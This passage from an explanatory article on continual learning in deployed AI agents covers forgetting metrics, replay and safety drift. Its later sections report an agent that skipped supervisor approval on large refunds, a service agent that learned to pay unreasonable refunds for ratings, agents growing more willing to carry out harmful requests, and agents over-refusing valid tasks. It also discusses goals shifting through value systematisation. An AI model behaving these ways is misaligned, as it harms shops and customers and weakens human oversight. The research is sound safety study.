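| Steering without rehearsal | 63.6% | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Steering with rehearsal | 74.8% | +11.1 | 5.7 |

Steering without rehearsal led to the least forgetting of the three learning methods. But the agent had learned almost nothing that it could forget, and its performance was the same at the end as at the start.

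A second experiment comes closer to the approval rule. The robot learned eight new tasks in sequence, and the researchers also retested it on four groups of older tasks. Success on the older groups fell by 41.6 points with LoRA and by 30.8 with steering alone, but rose by 1.6 with rehearsal. The forgetting score covered only the eight new tasks, so it could not detect the losses on the older ones. These results come from one trained model per method.

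Tablan and colleagues made a similar check on their banking agents. Without memory, Mistral Large solved 13 tasks at least once in four attempts. With notes from verdicts it solved 11 of those 13, and with notes from corrections it solved 10. The researchers say chance alone could explain losses of this size, which seems right with so few tasks. A check this small could also easily have missed a modest real loss.

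### When the loss happened

All of these measures compare two moments, so they leave out what happened in between. The area under the forgetting curve fills that gap by averaging the loss over time. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, counts the loss from the score just after the lesson, $a_k^{\text{post}}$, and treats any improvement as zero loss:

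$$\text{AUFC}_k = \frac{1}{T-t_0}\int_{t_0}^{T}\max\left(0,\; a_k^{\text{post}} - a_k(t)\right)dt$$

The support agent has seen 250 training cases since its refunds lesson. Its score on refunds stayed at or above 80% for the first 200 and fell to 60% over the last 50. If the fall was steady, the average loss over all 250 cases was only two points. If the same fall had happened over the first 50 cases and lasted, the average loss would have been 18 points. Backward transfer on refunds is −20 either way, but with the early fall, customers would have had worse answers for nearly the whole period.

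An average over time can also make a late collapse look mild, as Khadangi's own results show, so it should be reported with the final score. Khadangi trained small language models on general web text, then on Wikipedia articles, then on school maths problems, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The design with the least forgetting had an area of 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to perplexity about 1.6 times its level just after learning. Most rival designs scored above 1. Yet the perplexity of the model with the least forgetting on web text rose from 38 at the end of the web-text stage to 990 at the end of the run, a 26-fold increase.

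Choosing a model by its score on the newest task can also favour one that forgets more. When Khadangi removed two memory-like components from the model, perplexity on the newest task, a set of maths problems, improved from 31.3 to 26.8, but the area under the forgetting curve rose from 0.44 to 0.78.

A company with no continuous record can still run delayed retests, asking the refund questions again a week, a month and three months after the lesson. Retests matter even for an agent that learns only through notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes "functional forgetting", in which a note is still stored but newer notes rank above it in searches, so the agent no longer reads it. A test straight after the lesson would miss this, because few newer notes would have been added by then.

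The company should record how many cases and notes came between the lesson and the retest, because a lesson is easier to retain when the agent has handled little since. It should also run the retest on a copy of the agent, because retesting the original may refresh the lesson. The same paper separates four things to check if the agent fails: whether the store still holds the note, whether the search found it, whether the agent used it, and whether using it helped. These checks help the company choose a repair, since a missing note needs a different one from a note that the agent reads and ignores.

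### The hold rate

Tablan and colleagues measure retention by the hold rate, or how often the agent repeats a success on its next attempt at the same task:

$$h = P(\text{pass at attempt } t+1 \mid \text{pass at attempt } t)$$

Mistral Large retained 0.88 of its solutions when it learned from verdicts alone (the experience condition) and 0.65 when it also received corrections (the instruction condition), a difference of −0.23 (95% interval −0.47 to −0.02). Its success rates showed that it learned more with corrections, but it seemed to keep less of what it had learned.

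An agent can have a high hold rate with no memory at all, which is one reason that reading is too simple. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest has a success rate of 50% and a hold rate of 1. Passing a task once is evidence that the task is easy for that agent, and agents tend to pass easy tasks again. Mistral's hold rate was 0.61 without any memory, with a wide interval from 0.25 to 0.83, and barely higher under instruction, at 0.65. Claude Sonnet 5 gives better evidence that notes help an agent retain solutions. Its hold rate was 0.70 without memory and 0.83 with corrections, and the interval on the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.26.

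The two Mistral conditions also solved different tasks. Experience solved 16 tasks at least once and instruction solved 32, many of them hard. The published task-by-task results allow a closer comparison:

| Tasks | Held under experience | Held under instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks the agent solved | 23 of 26 (0.88) | 28 of 43 (0.65) |
| The 15 tasks solved in both conditions | 21 of 24 (0.88) | 20 of 27 (0.74) |
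| The 17 tasks solved only under instruction | | 8 of 16 (0.50) |

On the tasks they share, the gap shrinks from 23 points to about 13, and the counts are small enough that chance could explain the rest. Much of instruction's apparent weakness comes from having solved harder tasks. A hold rate should therefore be reported with the number of tasks solved, because an agent could look reliable by solving only the tasks it found easy.

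### Forgetting in agents that rewrite themselves

Parts of an agent other than its notes and weights can also change. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested four parts separately by letting an agent adapt to new tasks and then retesting it on old ones. They concluded that agents lose earlier abilities whichever part changes.

The first part was the workflow, meaning the agent's prompts and the order of its steps. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which is related to the banking test and simulates airline, retail and telecom customers. The researchers built a workflow on simple tasks, and another model then rewrote it in up to three rounds, using the agent's failures on complex tasks. The rewrites kept adding checks. Each check was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they made the agent reject valid but slightly unusual actions, or give up on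 conversations it could have saved.

The second was a library of at most 30 written skills for solving maths problems. The agent worked through algebra, then geometry, then number theory. Once the library was full, new skills replaced the ones the agent used least.

The third is the weights. Two small models wrote out their reasoning on medical exam questions and were then trained, using LoRA, on the attempts that reached the right answer. The training covered anatomy first, then biochemistry, then dentistry.

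The fourth was a memory of strategy notes for maths. The model built up notes on three branches of maths and then added notes on geometry, while its weights stayed frozen throughout.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, capability-preserving evolution, penalises changes that disturb what earlier tasks depended on. If $R_{t-1}$ is the agent before the update, the method looks for a new state $R$ that minimises

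$$L_t(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R, R_{t-1})$$

where $L_t$ is the error on the new tasks, $\Omega$ measures the disturbance, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. In practice, each part gets its own form of protection. The workflow's rewriter receives a reminder of the original aims and constraints. Similar skills merge instead of pushing each other out, and useful ones can't simply be deleted. The training penalises movement in weights that mattered earlier, and notes that have repeatedly proved useful become harder to overwrite.

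These are the scores on the old tasks after the agent had adapted to the new ones:

| What changed | Old tasks | Model | Ordinary adaptation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Simple customer service | GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow | Simple customer service | GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Skills | Algebra | GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Skills | Algebra | GPT-5 nano | 84.3% | 85.9% |
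| Weights | Anatomy | Qwen3 0.6B | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Weights | Anatomy | Llama 3.2 3B | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | Three branches of maths | Average of two models | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The last two columns compare two ways of adapting, so the 11-point gap for GPT-5.1 shows how much better the remedy did, not how much the agent forgot. The paper gives figures for the loss itself only for memory. The average on the old branches fell 2.3 points, from 83.9% before the geometry notes to 81.6% after them, and the remedy recovered most of the loss. The researchers also plot falling scores on algebra and anatomy as later subjects arrive.

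The evidence for forgetting is weaker than the paper's general claim. The largest gap, in the workflow result, is based on only 68 simple tasks, of which GPT-5.1 solved 27 after ordinary adaptation and 35 with the remedy. The other gaps in the table are below two points. None of these comparisons has a confidence interval, and the memory experiment used a single random seed. The remedy did score higher in every row, which supports the claim.

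The extra checks may simply have made the workflow worse at everything, so the workflow result may not show old skills being traded for new ones either. On the complex tasks it was adapting to, GPT-5.1 scored 23.9% with ordinary adaptation and 33.4% with the remedy. If the ordinary rewrites had traded old skills for new ones, they should have done better on those tasks.

Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why an update can harm old tasks. Suppose the agent is at a point where no small change would reduce its error on the old tasks, $L_{\text{old}}$. An update then moves it a small step $\eta$ in the direction that most reduces error on the new task, whose gradient is $g$. The error on the old tasks rises by approximately

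$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top} H g$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the old error rises in each direction. A large update does no harm, to this approximation, if the old tasks don't depend on the things it changes, while a smaller one can do damage if they do.

Because the loss grows with the square of the change, one, two and three equal updates in the same direction produce total losses of 1, 4 and 9 units. The invented losses in the approval rule example, measured from release, are close to this pattern at 1, 4 and 11 points, and the first was too small to notice. The derivation assumes a state that can change by tiny amounts, which suits weights but is at best an analogy for notes and workflows. The remedy's penalty generally measures change from the previous stage, so a long series of small, permitted changes could still take an agent far from its reviewed version.

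### Loss, revision and deletion

Yu and colleagues tested retention on algebra, where correct answers stay correct, so every fall in the score was a loss. A shop's rules can change, and a remedy that protects well-tested notes could then protect outdated ones. If the returns policy changed, for example, the note on the old policy would have more successful cases behind it than any other note in the agent's memory.

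Suppose the invented shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 for orders placed from 1 October. The agent should apply the 14-day limit to a lamp bought in November and the 30-day limit to one bought in September. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes correcting a false record from marking a true one as no longer current. The 30-day rule was never false, so the agent should keep it with an end date. If it overwrote the rule, it would refuse returns from September customers who were still within their 30 days.

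A customer may be entitled to have the shop erase her address and her past complaints. In that case, it isn't enough to give a note an end date or rank it lower in searches, because the note is still there. The same paper points out that deleting a record doesn't necessarily remove its influence on summaries the agent wrote from it. If one of those summaries says that a customer in a certain village often complains about couriers, the company has to find and rewrite it too.

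This makes it harder to keep good records, because the logs and old versions that let a company repair a bad note or roll the agent back can also contain data it has promised to erase. Rolling back to September would restore the 30-day rule for everyone, and possibly the customer's address. The company would have to reapply every later revision and deletion before putting the agent back into use. If the agent had been trained on the conversation, the reliable way to remove it would be to retrain from a version that had not been trained on it.

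A test set can allow for all this if every item carries one of three marks. "Keep" means the old answer is still right. "Revise" means a particular new answer has replaced it, and "delete" means the agent should no longer have the information. Here are three invented agents on a test of 100 items, all of which they answered in the old way at release:

| Agent | Still gives the old answer (of 100) | Kept correctly (of 80) | Revised correctly (of 15) | Deleted correctly (of 5) |
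|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Updated properly | 78 | 78 | 15 | 5 |
| Forgot useful things | 78 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that still quotes the old returns period and still reveals the customer's address gets full marks for raw retention, which is the first column of numbers. An agent that lost two useful answers and one that lost 22 both score 78. The company should report the three marks separately, because adding them up would let success on one hide failure on another, as when an agent that forgot everything gets a perfect score for deletion.

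An agent that replies "I don't know" to a revised item has dropped the old rule without learning the new one, and the score should show this separately from repeating the old rule. Deleted items need several differently worded questions, including some that could draw out a summary. It also helps to compare the agent with a copy that never had the data, because an agent can guess somebody's village correctly without remembering it. Revised items also need delayed retests, because the note about the 14-day rule can slip down the search results and the agent may then go back to 30 days.

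The marks have to be in place before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a company could call an unwelcome loss a revision afterwards. Someone with authority over the rule should set each mark and the date it takes effect. The approval rule for large refunds is a "keep" item until the shop changes it. If a customer tells the agent that large refunds no longer need approval, and the agent stops asking, the test should count that as a loss.

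## Reading speed and retention together

The invented support agent learned about the new product faster than it learned anything else, but that lesson also damaged its earlier abilities the most. Real systems often show this pattern, because whatever lets an agent change quickly also makes its existing knowledge easier to change. Some methods weaken this trade-off, preventing most of the forgetting while hardly slowing the learning.

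### Why new learning disturbs old

A hypothetical model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both set to 5. It handles refunds correctly when $a + b = 10$ and the new product correctly when $a = 7$. Training on the new product moves $a$ from 5 to 7 and leaves $b$ alone, so the sum becomes 12 and refunds are off by 2. The error on refunds grows by as much as the error on the new product shrinks, so if the company stops training halfway, at $a = 6$, both tasks are off by 1.

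Yet $a = 7$, $b = 3$ would solve both. Training did not reach that solution because the product examples contained no information about refunds. It is a different problem when the model lacks the capacity for both tasks, as when one needs $a = 7$ and another needs $a = 5$.

In a real model, let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the error on the old and new tasks. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the old error by approximately

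$$-\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the old task improves as well. If they oppose each other, it gets worse, and a step twice as large does about twice the damage. (The squared formula in the previous section covers the case where the old gradient is zero.)

Newer notes in a memory store can outrank older ones in searches, causing functional forgetting, in which the older notes remain stored but no longer reach the model. If the agent reads the five best-matching notes before each answer, and three new notes about product returns rank highest, only two of its old refund notes still reach the model. An agent that saves more notes can learn faster, but its old notes also get crowded out sooner.

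Reading more notes helps but uses more tokens on every question. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment with questions about long conversations. Raising the agent's reading allowance from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history and by 3.8 points when it held everything. Crowding can't fully explain losses, though. In the paper's Mem0 experiment, where memory eventually made the agent worse, regular tidying cut the store from 3,858 tokens to about 1,800. The agent still ended up worse than with no accumulated memory, possibly because some of the notes were bad.

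If other notes crowd one out, a company can restore it by removing them. It can't restore an overwritten weight this way, so most research on easing the trade-off between speed and retention concerns weights.

### How far the model moves

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training a model on a new task. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model correct answers from another source and makes it more likely to produce them. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training the support agent on replies its supervisor had written would be supervised fine-tuning. If the supervisor only marked the agent's replies right or wrong, those marks could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

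The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation. They tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning improved scores on the trained task and hardly changed scores on these other tests. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the trained task but lowered the other scores much more, especially after training on maths.

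What predicted the loss was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over questions $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two models answer identically. It grows when the new model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. In this invented example, a question has two acceptable answers, one short and one long:

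| | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Wrong answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| New model A | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 1.68 |
| New model B | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.63 |

Both new models are right 98% of the time, but B now usually gives long answers, whereas the original usually gave short ones. The task didn't require this change. Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like A because the model trains on answers it was already likely to give. Supervised fine-tuning can produce B if the person writing the examples prefers long answers.

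To test the relationship thoroughly, the researchers used a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%, a lower figure that the researchers attributed to noisier measurements. That is still a strong relationship, but it leaves too much unexplained for a company to rely on the divergence instead of retesting old skills.

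They also tested whether reinforcement learning itself reduced forgetting. They calculated which correct digit labels required the least divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. By this reasoning, a supervisor who lightly edits the agent's own reply should cause less forgetting than one who writes a new reply.

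This works best when the model can already do the task some of the time. A proof in the paper implies that if the original model is right with probability $p$, the smallest shift that makes it always right is $-\log p$. (This shift is the divergence measured in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well.) The minimum is 0.92 for a model that starts out right 40% of the time and 4.6 for one that starts at 1%. A model that never produces the right answer gets no reward to learn from. The support agent is unlikely to guess that the returns period is now 14 days. New facts of that kind make up a good share of what a supervisor corrects, and they are usually better kept in notes.

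Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task worsens performance on old ones, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models. Each of their experiments taught only one new task, whereas a deployed agent may learn hundreds in succession.

### Replaying old data

In the two-weight example, mixing a few refund questions into the product lesson would have pushed $b$ towards 3. This technique is called replay, or rehearsal. Choosing how much to use is difficult because more replay protects old skills better but leaves less training for the new material.

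*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own errors to set how much old text to replay. The method scores each new text by how much worse the model predicts it than a specialist model already trained on such texts, and each old text by how much worse the model predicts it than the original model did. The highest-scoring texts from both groups go into the next round of training. There is no replay at first, because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet. Later, replay makes up 19 to 32% of the training, concentrated on whatever the model is forgetting most.

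The researchers trained existing language models on legal or German text. For a 12-billion-weight model learning legal text, replay on demand produced 43% less forgetting than a fixed 10% share of replay at the same level of adaptation (an increase in error on general text of 0.071, against 0.125). The results for a 9-billion-weight model learning German show how much of the forgetting was avoidable. Lower is better in every column:

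| Training | Error on German text | Added error on general text | Loss on ability tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Fixed replay, 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Replay on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Either kind of replay removed more than 90% of the added error on general text, and the model still learned German about as well as before. This is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between learning and retention. With fixed replay, the model retained slightly more than with replay on demand but learned slightly less, so some trade-off remained after replay removed the avoidable forgetting.

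Replay on demand requires someone to train the specialist model and score twice as many texts as the training uses. It also depends on having the right old data. The developer of the 9-billion-weight model hasn't released its original training data, so Thede and colleagues substituted another model's, and they think this is why the method did less well on the ability tests. If the support agent's replay set contained no large refunds, replay might not help preserve the approval rule.

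Like a comparison with the reviewed version, the method measures forgetting from a fixed starting point, so a text returns to training once small losses on it add up. But the experiments used large collections of text on one new subject, which is quite different from the few corrections a support agent receives each day.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Another approach is to let some parts of a model change quickly and others slowly. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that an ordinary language model already has the two extremes, a working state that changes with every token it reads and weights that never change after training. Their design, from Google, adds a chain of components that update at speeds in between. When a fast component overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back by helping to set the fast component's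 starting point.

To test this, the researchers adapted two existing models, with about 3 and 8 billion weights, by training them on a further 15 billion tokens. The adapted models then learned to sort short texts into categories, including 77 kinds of banking enquiry. They did better than the same models relying on their context windows, and better than a regularisation method that protects important weights.

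In another test, a model had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The version relying on its context window lost almost everything it had gained. A version with three extra speeds came close to the scores that the context-window version had reached when it learned each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues chart the results of both tests without printing the scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

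In the published tests of finding facts in long texts, a model with the multi-speed memory scored higher than an ordinary model in 11 of 18 tests, lower in six and the same in one. On the simplest task, finding a passkey in about 16,000 tokens, it scored 100% and the ordinary model scored 79.8%, but on the other tasks the two were never more than 3.3 points apart. Finding a fact in one text is a different skill from remembering last month's lesson, so these scores are weak evidence about retention.

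Versions of the design whose slowest component updated more often adapted more readily but had weaker long-term memory and did worse on long documents. A company can get a rough equivalent of the design without a new kind of model by saving corrections in notes immediately and training only repeatedly confirmed lessons into the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also recommends this division.

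### Why one combined score misleads

Two hypothetical agents receive the same lessons. Agent X gains 40 points on new tasks and loses 20 on old ones through forgetting, while agent Y gains 25 and loses 5. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives both a score of 20.

Agent X may be the better choice for a fraud filter, because fraudsters keep changing their methods and some of the schemes it forgets will have gone out of use. Agent Y may suit helping nurses check drug doses, because most prescriptions are for drugs it already knew and a wrong dose can injure someone. Even a loss of five points could be too much for that job.

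If $G$ is the gain and $F$ the forgetting, a buyer could weigh them as

$$S = G - \lambda F$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of points of gain the buyer would give up to save one point of old ability. Agent X scores $40 - 20\lambda$ and agent Y scores $25 - 5\lambda$. Simple subtraction sets $\lambda$ to 1, which is the only value at which the two agents tie. At $\lambda = 0.5$, X wins by 30 to 22.5. At $\lambda = 4$, Y scores 5 and X scores −40.

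If all mistakes were equally serious, $\lambda$ would be the ratio of old questions to new ones, which is 9 for a shop where nine in ten questions are about old matters. Mistakes are rarely equally serious, and anyone who publishes only a combined score has chosen $\lambda$ for every buyer.

Reporting both numbers is better, but a single pair still describes only one setting of each method. Most methods have some adjustment, such as the size of the training steps or the share of replay, that trades gain against forgetting. With smaller steps, agent X might gain 25 points and forget only 3, which would make it better than Y for everyone. To find out, the company has to run each method at several settings and plot the results as a curve. These invented figures are read from two such curves:

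| Most forgetting the buyer will accept | Best gain, X's method | Best gain, Y's method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 | 25 |
| 10 points | 28 | 29 |
| 20 points | 40 | 31 |

Based on the top row, the dosing assistant's buyer would choose Y's method, and based on the bottom row, the fraud filter's buyer would choose X's. Shenfeld and colleagues drew their curves this way, training dozens of models with each method and keeping those with the best trade-offs. Each method should get the same number of settings, because more tries make a lucky result more likely. The company should also redraw the curve as the agent gains experience, since learning that helps at first can do harm later, as it did for the Mem0 agent.

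### A sound test protocol

A curve is only as good as the tests behind it, and several things can pass for learning or retention in a careless test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* supplies many of the safeguards below, starting with a frozen control. This is a copy of the agent that answers the same questions at the same times but keeps nothing it learns. The benefit of learning at time $t$ is then

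$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{learning}}(t) - P_{\text{frozen}}(t)$$

If the learning agent's score rises from 60% to 72% while the frozen copy's rises from 60% to 69%, learning accounts for only 3 of the 12 points. The rest might come from easier questions or a repaired tool. Without the frozen copy, the company would credit all 12 points to learning.

The agents also need equal experience and equal computing. An agent that has seen 500 corrected conversations may beat one that has seen 200 without being the better learner. A memory system may also do well just because it puts more text in front of the model. The company can check this by giving another frozen copy the plain conversation history in its context window. If that copy does equally well, the memory system has added nothing beyond a longer context. Extra attempts can also look like learning. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time will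 succeed at least once in three independent tries 78% of the time, an apparent gain of 38 points.

Testing several task orders helps separate the effect of a lesson's position from the effect of the method. In the support agent's run, the lesson on the new product came last, so no later lesson could make the agent forget it, while the lesson on refunds came first and the agent had the longest time to forget it. The company could test all six orders of three lessons, but ten lessons have more than 3.6 million orders, so it would have to pick a few at random.

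Delayed retests help the company distinguish lasting knowledge from short-lived gains. If the agent beats its frozen copy by 46 points just after the product lesson and by 23 a month later, it has retained half its gain. This ratio is meaningful only if the first test shows a gain.

Feedback in a test often comes much sooner than it would in use. In both the banking experiment and the *Evo-Memory* tests, agents found out how they had done after every task. Suppose 30 customers a day ask about a new courier, and the support agent needs one correction to get the answer right. It makes one mistake if feedback is immediate, but 30 if a supervisor reads the conversations in the evening. A fraud filter may have to wait weeks for a cardholder to dispute a payment. A company that ignores these delays will overestimate how fast its agent adapts. The test should delay feedback by as long as it would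 take to arrive in use, and leave out any that would never arrive.

Finally, the test questions and their answers must stay out of the agent's memory, or the company may mistake looking up an answer for having learned a skill. The company should search the memory store for both before testing, and the test should include new versions of familiar problems as well as exact repeats. An agent can also save material during the test, which is another reason to test a copy. Mem0 kept saving notes while it answered the 50 test questions, and this produced small differences from the reset agent even before any training.

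Six task orders at five settings make 30 training runs, each with months of retests, and few companies will do that for every change. A company that can't do it all should probably test fewer settings, which leaves a rougher curve. The frozen control and the search for leaked answers take little work by comparison, and without them the company can't tell whether the agent learned anything.

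## Changes in safety behaviour, and how long a test result stays valid

After its three lessons, the invented support agent asks for approval on 88 of every 100 large refunds. It still has the tool for asking a supervisor and could have used it on the other 12. Pacchiardi and colleagues would call this a change in propensity. A propensity is what a system tends to do in given conditions, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting that it doesn't know, whereas a capability is what it can do, such as looking up an order or planning a long task.

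The two need different tests. If the company asks the agent directly whether large refunds need approval, and the agent answers yes every time, that shows it knows the rule. To find out whether the agent follows the rule, the company has to watch it handle refunds in ordinary conversations, including ones with impatient customers. The harm from a weaker propensity also depends on the agent's permissions. Skipping approval on 12% of large refunds is a small problem if the payment tool has a low limit and a serious one if it has no limit.

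Learning one thing can change an agent's behaviour in other ways because a lesson usually includes more than its main subject. A note on how the agent satisfied an angry customer may be about delivery times, but it also records that the agent went ahead and that doing so worked.

### Agents that learn through notes

Some of the clearest evidence of changes in safety behaviour comes from agents whose weights never changed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents work through harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home and store notes on what they learned. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how often they complied. With notes prepared in advance, all seven models complied more often on all three safety tests, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

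In another set of runs, the agents added notes as they worked. Notes make a prompt longer, and long prompts can themselves make a model perform worse. To check for this, the researchers also ran the agents without notes but with their instructions padded to the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web requests that the agents carried out:

| Model | Before learning | With notes | Padding, no notes |
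|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Padding made little difference, so the content of the notes was the cause. The researchers read cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes explained how to get something done and gave little guidance on when to hold back. In a minority of cases, the notes had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. These made up 39% of the safe-to-unsafe cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated home. That part of the increase looks like a gain in capability, since the agent may have been just as willing to do the task before.

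Reading more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Compliance rose early and stayed above its starting level.

The researchers also let agents learn from harmful requests. Notes on refusing such requests limited the increase, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started refusing some of those too. If a company responds to one bad refund by storing many examples of refusal, its agent could start turning down valid refunds.

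*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger change in a coding agent. The agent took notes over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, and the researchers then asked it to write harmful code. In a separate experiment, another agent's workflow was rewritten automatically over 20 rounds to improve its programming scores. The last column in each group shows the effect of a simple remedy, adding a safety instruction to the prompt.

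| What changed | Refused: before | After | With instruction | Harmful code: before | After | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent was instructed to treat the notes as references and make its own decision, which helped but did not restore the original behaviour. The rewritten workflow, which generated three answers and combined them, looked harmless. But the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might also be the most harmful.

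Another of their experiments closely resembles the invented support agent. A simulated service agent handled customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour on these questions was stable through round 50 but much worse at round 60. The logs record that between those rounds it paid an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. Ten questions in one simulation is weak evidence, but a test at round 50 would not have revealed the coming change.

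Shao and colleagues tested whether other models would take the same kind of shortcut. They wrote 40 short histories of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance, and had seven models read them before handling a new case. On average, the models chose an action that fitted the history but harmed someone's interests 71.8% of the time, or 51.4% with the added instruction. They never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the figures measure how models react to misleading experience, not how often real agents acquire it.

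Shao and colleagues also studied weight changes in models trained on problems that the models themselves had generated. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A short course of safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. The models were not serving users at the time, so these results are only indirect evidence about learning in use.

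In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to link each safety failure to something specific the agent had learned. Their agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user with 89 files, including emails, calendars and health records. Each of the 48 sequences contained five tasks that the agent could learn from and five safety tests. For example, an agent might learn to combine insurance and calendar records for a medical appointment, and later encounter the same records while handling a request from an employer. The researchers switched learning off during the safety tests, never showed the agent its safety scores, and ran a non-learning copy for comparison.

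The learning agents completed more tasks than their non-learning copies in all but one combination of model and learning method. In every combination, they also failed safety tests that the copies passed. But the researchers had searched for this contrast by keeping tests that the copies handled safely, then revising them up to five times to find ones that the learning agents failed. The result shows that harmless lessons can cause such failures, but does not measure how common they are.

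All three studies simulated use, and none followed a product with real customers.

### What developers' own training shows

The best-known example of one lesson affecting unrelated behaviour comes from one-off fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of insecure code and found that it acted against its developers' aims in areas unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues point out that someone had deliberately chosen the insecure examples, whereas their own agents went wrong without any such examples. The finding therefore supports the claim that a narrow lesson can spread, but it can't show whether a day's ordinary customer conversations would contain such a lesson.

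In a milder case, a developer rewarded a chatty style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company eventually traced the change to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

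In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage nerdiness gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the personality off as with it on. OpenAI describes a loop that could strengthen the habit, in which rewarded answers contain the creatures, some of the model's answers become training examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model then mentions the creatures more often.

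OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and picked up the habit too, so the company added an instruction to suppress it. The habit arose in the developer's training across several releases, not through learning in use, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who tests a learning agent. No standard safety test counts mentions of goblins. OpenAI found the pattern because users complained about the model's tone and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its replies asked colleagues to count them.

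### How an agent's goals might change

These experiments measure behaviour. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, argues that learning during deployment could also change an agent's goals. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, sets out three ways this could happen, supported by argument rather than experiment.

One is that the developer loses control over what the agent generalises from. During training, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. If the support agent learns from customers' ratings, its job rewards it for being generous with the shop's money.

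Safety behaviour can also change through value systematisation, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo. An agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. The support agent has instructions to please customers and to protect the shop from fraud, which conflict when a refund request is doubtful. An agent reflecting on such conflicts might conclude that both rules exist to maximise repeat business. It would then break either rule when doing so brought a customer back. A learning agent could carry that conclusion into later sessions.

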